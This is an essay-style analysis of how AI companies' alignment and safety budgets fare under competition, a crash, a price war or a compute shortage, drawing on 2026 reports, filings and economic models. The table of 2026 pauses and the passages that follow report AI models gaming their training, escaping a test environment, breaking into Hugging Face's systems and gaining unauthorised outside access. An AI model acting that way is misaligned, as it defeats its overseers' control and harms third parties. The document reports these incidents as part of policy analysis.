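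*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin objects that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also criticises a second, weaker document that accompanies the policy, because it contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both documents as giving the company necessary flexibility.

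Kaplan's reason is a version of the "someone else will" excuse that Dewatripont and Tirole analysed. Its strength depends on how much of the danger would move to other companies. Suppose Anthropic's next model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. If Anthropic stopped, its customers would go to rivals, which might raise the chance of a disaster there by 0.8 percentage points. Stopping would reduce the total risk by only 0.2 points, at an enormous cost to the company. If the rivals' risk rose by only 0.1 points, stopping would reduce the total by 0.9 points. Neither Anthropic nor its critics can measure how much risk would move, and the calculation leaves out the chance that one company's pause would persuade other companies or governments to act.

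The change is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety promise, since Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason. Lack of money can't have been the cause, because investors had put $30 billion into the company earlier the same month. But the policy had never set the size of the alignment budget, so dropping one of its promises may not have taken any researchers or chips away from alignment work. The new version also resembles the outcome at BP, which still had to publish climate data but dropped its far more expensive investment plan.

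### Costs that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in 2026

In the same year, both companies repeatedly slowed work that could have helped them get ahead of competitors. Most of the interruptions affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training where a model learns by trial and error on set tasks.

| When (2026) | Company | What it gave up | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Three days of training on one model, which it discarded | Signs that the model had learned to game its training |
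| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training tasks, for about a month | Faulty tasks arriving faster than staff could check them |
| Spring | Anthropic | The work of about 150 product engineers, and most new features | Growing security risks |
| July | OpenAI | Internal use of a model built for long tasks | Failures that earlier tests had missed |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it planned to release | A break-in by its models and strong test results |
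| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training tasks, for several weeks | Its models' unauthorised access to outside systems |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model that gained limited internet access |

The Anthropic entries come from the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also mentions that researchers temporarily left work on new models to help with safeguards and security. Most teams had returned to their previous work by early summer. This kind of security also protects the company's own models from theft, so only some of the cost counts as responsibility spending.

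OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the July pause. Two events led to the longer pause in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. In July, OpenAI models under test had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety rules. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold even after the two-week August pause ended, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers the September pause.

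None of this appears as a sum of money in any budget. OpenAI kept the chips busy in August with smaller training jobs and tests of its safeguards, so it mainly lost time. That delay could be serious, because rivals may release a better model in the meantime. Anthropic said in August that it saw no need to slow down, which would have given a company concerned only with staying ahead a good reason to keep going.

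Anthropic had paused some of its own riskier training for several weeks that summer, so OpenAI may have lost less ground than it seemed. A pause, like the product development delays that Mezzanotti and Simcoe studied, is less risky when rivals have the same trouble.

Other motives are easy to find. OpenAI paused after a widely known break-in, when regulators and customers were watching and another incident could have been extremely expensive. It had also written its own rules on cyber risk and would have looked bad if it had ignored them a few weeks later. Nearly every cost in the table followed a failure or a warning that the company had seen. These episodes show that companies under strong competition will pay for safety when danger is obvious, but not that they keep funding research on problems that have not appeared yet. Some critics would say the failures happened because the companies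 had spent too little beforehand.

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August is a more lasting expense. Constantin reports that it adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for it. If it covered a quarter of OpenAI's compute, it would add 5 percent to the company's total compute cost, and if it covered half, 10 percent. Fortune (2026) reports that under the new procedures, staff must stop a training run or test if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, so false alarms may also interrupt work.

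This figure is separate from the 20 percent that OpenAI promised in 2023, and the money pays for supervising present models rather than researching future ones. It may still be more durable. The monitoring cost rises automatically as OpenAI does more of the work it covers, whereas the Superalignment team had to request its compute again every quarter. To save money, OpenAI would have to run risky training without the monitoring or narrow its definition of risky, and its own staff would probably notice either change.

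Amodei, replying to Calvin, gave a longer list of things Anthropic had done for safety at a cost to its business, including strict filters against biological misuse, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive but thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. Most of these measures reduce sales and would not appear in an alignment budget, so a company could accept such losses while giving its alignment researchers too few chips.

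### Anthropic's estimate for one week in July

In September 2026 Anthropic published the share of its research compute that goes to safety, which seems to be the first such figure from a leading AI company. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic published the figure days after Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down together. Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because outsiders can check it more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

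According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. That compute excludes what the company used to answer customers' questions, so safety research must have used a smaller share of its total compute. Safety accounted for about 12 percent of the research and development that AI systems carried out.

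Anthropic considers the 6 percent a conservative estimate because it leaves out work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as compute for classifiers, which are programs that check for dangerous requests and answers. The company also said that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model, so the share doesn't measure its overall safety effort. If a quarter of a company's researchers worked on safety, and each of the others used about five times as much compute as each safety researcher, safety would use about 6 percent of the compute. Safety's share is higher in work done by AI systems, which fits this explanation if large training runs make up less of that work.

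The argument is limited because at least some alignment research can use a great deal of compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted far more than it received. A low share of compute may mean that Anthropic's safety researchers had all the chips they wanted, or that managers refused their requests. Anthropic has not said how many requests for compute each group made or how many it granted, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

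A single week can't show a trend either. July's share may have been higher or lower than the share a year earlier, and the week came before the pauses in August. A pause can change the share even if safety research stays the same. If safety used 6 units of compute and other research used 94, halving the other research would raise the safety share to about 11 percent without giving safety researchers any more chips. Similarly, a large training run during the chosen week would lower the share.

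A low share can still be a large amount. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. If half of that went to research and development, 6 percent of that portion would be about $1.2 billion a year, nearly three times what the company spent on all its computing in 2023. The half is a guess, but Anthropic's safety researchers are very likely using far more compute than they could have had three years ago, even if their share has fallen.

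No comparable figure from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI seems to be public. The nearest is for staff at Google DeepMind, where researchers wrote in August 2024 that their main safety and alignment group had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024. The group would then have nearly doubled in less than two years, but its growth doesn't show its share of the company or how many chips it could use. Counting published papers is no better, because a company may keep its research secret. A company that publishes more product news will also seem to care less about safety, even if its safety work hasn't changed.

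Even if the other companies published a percentage, each might count differently. Much research, such as work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, improves both safety and capability. Anthropic left such research out of its figure, and another company could include it and report a far higher share for the same work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify everything perfectly. They want rules that still work when companies relabel what they do, and would count doubtful cases as work on capabilities. The definition matters most if a share becomes a target, because companies can relabel work much more easily than they can reassign chips.

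Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these from within. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between safety research, other research and serving customers. Auditors would check that the chips they can see are used as reported and that the company has no others. Quarterly reports of this kind since 2023 would have shown how much compute OpenAI gave to alignment and whether Anthropic's 6 percent was a rise or a fall.

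## How alignment budgets would fare in a crash, a price war or a compute shortage

An AI company's alignment budget pays for several kinds of work, and hard times would affect some more than others. Some of this work improves products. Some is long-term research that has no buyer yet, which a company can put off for a year without delaying a launch. Other work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities and building filters that block requests for help with weapons, has to happen before the model can go on sale. The company may have promised this work in its own rules, or a customer or the law may require it. Work the law requires is no longer voluntary, but it uses the same staff and chips as the rest.

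### A crash

Nobody has a good estimate of how likely a crash is. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written for an October 2026 meeting on AI safety strategy, Chen (2026) asked for the chance that the leading AI companies would lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One of about five commenters reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, gave a 10 percent chance, and said their own guess would have been higher. Neither guess has a published calculation behind it, and both predate the bad news about OpenAI's sales.

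OpenAI and Anthropic would both enter a crash with a great deal of money and much larger bills.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $50 billion a year at November's rate | $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year |
| Growth | None in two months, after about 50% in the third quarter | About 45% in the third quarter |
| Money in hand | $130 billion | $131 billion before its share sale |
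| Cash flow | −$45 billion expected in 2026 | +$3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Computing commitments | $750 billion through 2030 | $895 billion, $70 billion of it due within 12 months |

Most of the OpenAI figures come from leaks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cautions that such figures often don't follow standard accounting, and OpenAI wouldn't explain how it calculates its yearly rate. OpenAI's revenue is about 20 percent below its plan for the quarter. According to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, the company will use up 80 percent more cash this year than it expected in January, and another $40 billion in 2027. It has cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by early November. The figure for its computing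 commitments comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's position looks stronger. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). It also reported a net loss of $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge. The figures for cash and quarterly growth come from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's filing for its public share sale. That sale raised $81 billion in November, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), but part of the money went to existing shareholders who sold alongside the company. Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, and EconoTimes'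 *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions a further $150–175 billion of expected computing payments outside the stated total.

By a rough calculation, if OpenAI's revenue fell by 80 percent and its costs stayed the same, its $130 billion would last about 20 months, because it would lose $40 billion a year on top of the $40 billion it already expects to use up in 2027. The same fall would cut Anthropic's revenue to about $14 billion a year, leaving it $56 billion short of its computing bill for the next 12 months before it paid any salaries. It could cover that gap for a little over two years, and longer with the money from the share sale. Both companies would cut costs well before then. But most of Anthropic's commitments fall due after the first year, so it couldn't simply wait for a long crash to end.

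Alignment researchers' salaries are tiny compared with these sums. A team of 500 people who cost $1 million each would cost $500 million a year, or 0.7 percent of Anthropic's computing bill. A company could keep such a team through a moderate crash and would save little by dismissing it. This is only slightly reassuring, because Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in 2023 even though it could easily have afforded to keep it.

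In a general crash, alignment researchers who kept their jobs might have more compute than they had during the boom. Anthropic buys most of its compute through multi-year contracts signed long before it uses the chips, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic analysis that draws on the company's filing. If customers left, Anthropic would still have to pay for those chips and would struggle to rent them out at a good price.

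The company would probably release fewer models and so need less pre-release testing, but it would still have to monitor the models people were using. Managers trying to win customers back would have good reason to protect work that makes products more reliable. Long-term research would be most at risk, as basic and applied research were when American companies had to refinance in 2008. If the company came close to bankruptcy, it might cut even a cheap team, because creditors would want every part of the business to earn money.

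Charities could not easily make up for the cuts. Chen suspects that the main donors to AI safety, including AI companies' employees, the OpenAI Foundation and the investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, hold much of their wealth in AI. Another large funder, Coefficient Giving, supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next $40 billion a year in charitable funding for AI safety depends on OpenAI and Anthropic selling shares to the public. Only Anthropic has done so. A crash would therefore reduce donations just as laid-off researchers were applying for them.

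One person who replied to Chen thought this might not matter much, because money for safety would be worth less in such a world. A crash might well mean that AI had stopped improving quickly, which would leave more time to solve the same problems. But investors could also lose faith in the companies' profits while the models kept improving, for example if prices collapsed because too many companies sold good models. The research would then be as urgent as before.

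### A price war

There are early signs of a price war. *钱”途未卜？* (卓 and 陈, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic have both lowered the prices of some models. It also reports a warning from the investor Steve Eisman that customers can easily switch between models and that cheap alternatives make it hard to keep prices up. Buyers have become more careful too. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40 percent reported AI savings of less than 10 percent.

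Even a modest price cut can take a large part of the money available for research. Suppose a company sells $50 billion of AI services a year and spends $30 billion running the models for customers, which leaves $20 billion for everything else. If it cuts prices by 15 percent and sells no more than before, revenue falls to $42.5 billion and the remainder to $12.5 billion, a drop of more than a third. Lower prices may attract more customers, but the company needs more chips to serve them.

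A price war can also encourage responsible conduct if enough buyers can see such conduct and will pay for it, as the earlier pricing example showed. Business customers find out within days whether an agent deletes the wrong files or invents results, so a company that can't offer the lowest price has a reason to spend more on preventing these errors.

Most customers notice a misuse filter only when it refuses something harmless, and some will then try a rival with looser rules, as New York's drivers chose lenient garages. A company could quietly loosen its filters to keep those customers. It would be more careful where a law set a minimum or a large customer, such as a bank, insisted on strict controls.

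Buyers can't see long-term alignment research, so they won't pay extra for it. The company's own researchers are best placed to notice a cut, and some of them care a great deal about the work and could leave for a competitor. Flammer found that American manufacturers facing cheap imports improved their treatment of staff more than anything else, so competition for skilled people might protect some of this research even when competition for customers doesn't.

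*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders told Axios the AI race may be impossible to reconcile with safety, mainly for financial reasons. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. The insiders argue that the leading developers can earn a return on their share only by staying ahead of rivals and keeping customers from switching to cheaper open models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doesn't believe companies can scale AI safely and wants them to stop using their compute to improve models.

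The opposing argument is that unsafe products lose money. Mills reports that President Trump and others point out that a company could face civil or criminal liability for a dangerous model. Akshay Krishnaswamy of the software company Palantir thinks people can work out how to scale AI safely. Anthropic's sales give the argument some support, since it has made safety a larger part of its public image than its rivals have and leads the market for business customers. But it also sells very good coding models, and coding ability has little to do with long-term safety research. One early tester of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding.

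A cautious reputation can also reduce sales. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, not alignment research, but it shows that some powerful buyers prefer fewer restrictions.

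Liability gives an AI company much less reason to prevent the worst disasters than to prevent ordinary failures, such as an agent that leaks a customer's data, because the company might be unable to pay for the damage from a disaster. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident. In a price war, buyers and courts would therefore mostly protect work on failures that have already happened or soon might.

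### A compute shortage

An AI company can be rich and still have too few chips. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and its own staff, and says that demand has historically exceeded supply, as Gan notes. Alignment researchers therefore compete with others in the company for chips.

The model by Hong and colleagues, in which a company divides scarce cash between capital and goodness, works just as well for compute. K now stands for the compute that goes into better models and customer service, and G for alignment compute. With 110 units, output of 20√K and the same benefit from goodness as before, the company chose 100 of K and 10 of G. Suppose a breakthrough then makes compute half as productive again, so output rises to 30√K, but new chips won't arrive for a year. The company looks for the split at which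 the last unit is equally valuable in both uses:

15/√K = 30/(20 + G), with K + G = 110

It gives 109.1 units to K and 0.9 to G.

| Compute | Output | K | G | Alignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20√K | 100 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 110 | 30√K | 109.1 | 0.9 | 0.8% |
| 220 | 30√K | 211 | 9.0 | 4.1% |

Alignment loses more than nine-tenths of its chips because compute has become more valuable elsewhere, even though nobody at the company cares less about safety. Even when the company's compute doubles, alignment gets slightly less than it had before the breakthrough, and the company would need 235 units of compute to bring alignment back to 10. A boom can therefore squeeze alignment work as badly as a slump. In the same model, a slump that halved the company's compute and left output at 20√K would leave alignment with 1.9 units, about twice what it has after the breakthrough if the company's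 compute doesn't grow.

American metal mines had a similar problem when metal prices rose, because the production lost to an hour of safety checks was then worth more. OpenAI was also in a similar position after ChatGPT's success, when its Superalignment team struggled to get chips although the company had plenty of money.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the benefit of alignment work stays the same while the models improve. If that benefit also rose by half, the company would go back to 100 units of K and 10 of G. Managers might well value safety more as their models improve, because more capable models can do more harm. They can measure the commercial gain from a breakthrough within weeks, but may not believe in the added danger until something goes wrong. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in 2026 mostly followed a failure or a clear warning.

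Hong and colleagues also assume that goodness adds nothing to output, but much alignment work does add to it. Suppose each unit of alignment compute adds half as much to output as a unit of ordinary compute. The company would then choose about 37 units of it before the breakthrough and 20 afterwards. That is still a large cut, but much smaller than a fall from 10 to 0.9. Managers short of chips would favour projects that help the product, and researchers who wanted compute would learn to propose them. Long-term research that doesn't help the product would gain nothing from this.

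Required safety work can further reduce funding for long-term research. If the company has to spend 5 of its 110 units on tests and monitoring before it can sell a model, it has 105 left to divide. Long-term research then gets about 0.45 units in the boom instead of 0.9. It would get even less if the required work made that research seem less necessary.

Some alignment research used to need few chips, which partly protected it from a compute shortage, but that protection may be disappearing. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". A company that moves this work from people to models will get more of it done when compute is plentiful, but a shortage will then interrupt work that salaried researchers could have continued.

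### Founders and the public-benefit form

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which could have exposed it to the kind of pressure that the hedge fund Elliott put on BP. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot. Anthropic arranged its voting rights so that such complaints would have little effect.

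Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a company run by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote, so an outside investor who wanted to close the alignment team couldn't outvote them.

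The founders could still cut the budget. The duty to balance interests allows directors to spend money on safety but doesn't set an amount, and none of the voting rules mentions alignment research. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. By his reading, Anthropic told investors that it plans to have AI improve AI and will lose to its rivals if it fails. Founders who believe that have a reason to move chips from alignment to capability research even without pressure from shareholders.

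The founders' voting control would protect Anthropic's alignment budget less in a crash that left the company short of money than after a disappointing quarter. Computing suppliers can demand payment whoever controls the board, and new lenders could make cost-cutting a condition of their loans.

### Fixed shares of compute

A company could promise a fixed share of its compute to alignment. In the boom example, keeping that share at the original 9.1 percent would have preserved all 10 units and reduced output from 313 units to about 300. When compute doubled, alignment would have received 20 units.

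A fixed share of compute is less helpful in a slump, because if the company's compute halved, alignment's would halve too. A fixed amount holds up in a slump but soon becomes trivial in a boom, as OpenAI's promise of a fifth of the compute it had secured by 2023 would have done. A company could promise the larger of the share and last year's amount, but that promise would be hardest to keep when the company had the least money.

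Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether compute for additional safety research should come from customers or from capability research. In Gan's model, a company begins with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. A regulator wants to minimize the risk of catastrophe but limits how much service customers may lose.

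If customers give up compute, they get less service while they wait for new models, but those models arrive on time. If capability research gives it up, every new model arrives later. Safety researchers then have more time to prepare for each level of capability, but people also spend longer exposed to each dangerous level before safer methods arrive. Customers lose too, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when rapid development ends.

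The better choice depends on how much of that freed compute customers could use. If they could use it all, their share would rise from 45 to 95 percent, and delay would deprive them of a lot of service. Gan calculates that each unit of lost service would then remove 0.084 units of risk if the compute came from customers and 0.062 if it came from capability research. If customers could use no more than their original 45 percent, the figure for capability research would rise to 0.111, making it the better source. The two sources are equally good if customers would end up with 63.5 percent.

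On these assumptions, raising safety's share of compute from 5 to about 15 percent by taking it from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Using more of the extra compute early lowers it to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early helps with every later model. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results show what follows from that scenario and don't measure how dangerous AI is. The 63.5 percent also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. It falls to 36.5 percent if each extra unit is worth as much as the last, and rises to about 240 percent or far higher if the value drops quickly. A figure above 100 means that the extra compute for safety should come from capability research, however much compute customers could use.

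The answer also changes once capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute. By Gan's rule, extra safety compute should then come from capability research, because a small cut there causes little delay. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it may have passed that point. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73 percent for everything else. But that remainder includes serving free users and the company's own use of its models, so capability research alone may take less than 64 percent.

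Gan found that a regulator doesn't need to know in advance how well safety research works to set a fixed share for it. In ten of the thirteen cases tested, choosing the share without that knowledge raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with an informed choice. The increase could reach 5.9 points when safety work also advanced capability, as it often does in practice.

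The model assumes that a regulator can see how the company divides its compute and enforce the division, and that the company has no aims of its own. These assumptions remove most of the difficulty of holding a company to its commitment. A company that has only promised a share of its compute to safety can drop the promise at the next budget meeting, or meet it on paper by relabeling other work as safety. A contract would help only if the other party wanted to enforce it. A law would be harder to undo, since the company would have to persuade legislators to change it.

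### Published and audited figures

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) treat relabelling as one of the main problems to solve. They want each AI company to log all its computing work, including the chip-hours, the person responsible and the code or data involved. AI systems and human reviewers would then classify the work. Anything that improved capabilities at all would count as capability work, even if it also improved safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that had been classified as non-capability work, and an outside auditor would check them.

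In an invented example of such a report, capability research uses 64 percent of compute, other research 4 percent, filters against misuse 4 percent and customers 19 percent. Most of the rest is idle. A company that halved its alignment research would have to report a visibly smaller number or lie to the auditor.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method is good enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. A company might run experiments on undeclared chips or describe capability research as something else. They believe extra checks could reduce the error to about 6 percent, which may be good enough to verify a large cut in capability research but is much less useful for checking a small safety budget. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, it is larger than the entire 4 percent share for non-capability research in their example. Anthropic's own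 estimate for safety in July 2026 was only about 6 percent of its research compute.

They designed the method to verify limits on capability work, and such limits don't by themselves pay for alignment. In one of their illustrations of a slowdown, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute, while serving customers takes 51 percent. A company could meet the limit by selling more of its existing services, so alignment would need its own minimum.

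As long as publication is voluntary, the company can stop publishing, as hundreds of companies did with their climate targets for 2020. Dean and Larsen would first put the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish, and later in financial reports or other documents where a false statement carries real liability. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers much more carefully if they could face penalties for errors. Auditors could also weaken the system by being too friendly with the companies they audit. Mills reports that some existing AI evaluators are distrusted because they have close ties to the industry and share investors and donors with it.

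Publication also does little to prevent a cut if the audience welcomes it, as many of BP's investors did. Customers in a price war might likewise welcome an AI company's decision to move chips from alignment research to speed up its service.

### Rules for the whole industry

A rule that binds every competitor solves part of this problem. A company that alone spends $1 on alignment for every $100 of sales has to charge more than its rivals or earn less. If its rivals have to spend the same share, they can all raise prices by about 1% without losing customers to each other. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes.

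According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but that the rest of its plan for slowing AI development has to apply across the industry. This makes sense for a company that fears losing customers, but it also lets one large competitor block most of the plan by refusing to join.

A voluntary agreement among the companies would be easy to leave and, like the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, could bring accusations of illegal collusion. A law would avoid both problems, but a later government could repeal it or decline to enforce it. Trump has repeatedly said he won't slow AI down. In a crash, companies could also argue that they couldn't afford the required spending, and a government worried about a recession might agree. Eisman thinks a collapse in AI investment could well cause a recession in the United States.

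The law's reach matters most in a price war. If it covered only American companies, a foreign developer could skip alignment research and offer a cheaper model, and American customers might switch to it. The government could apply the same requirement to every model sold in the country, much as it applies safety standards to imported cars. It would have much more trouble enforcing the requirement on open models, because customers can download and run them on their own machines.
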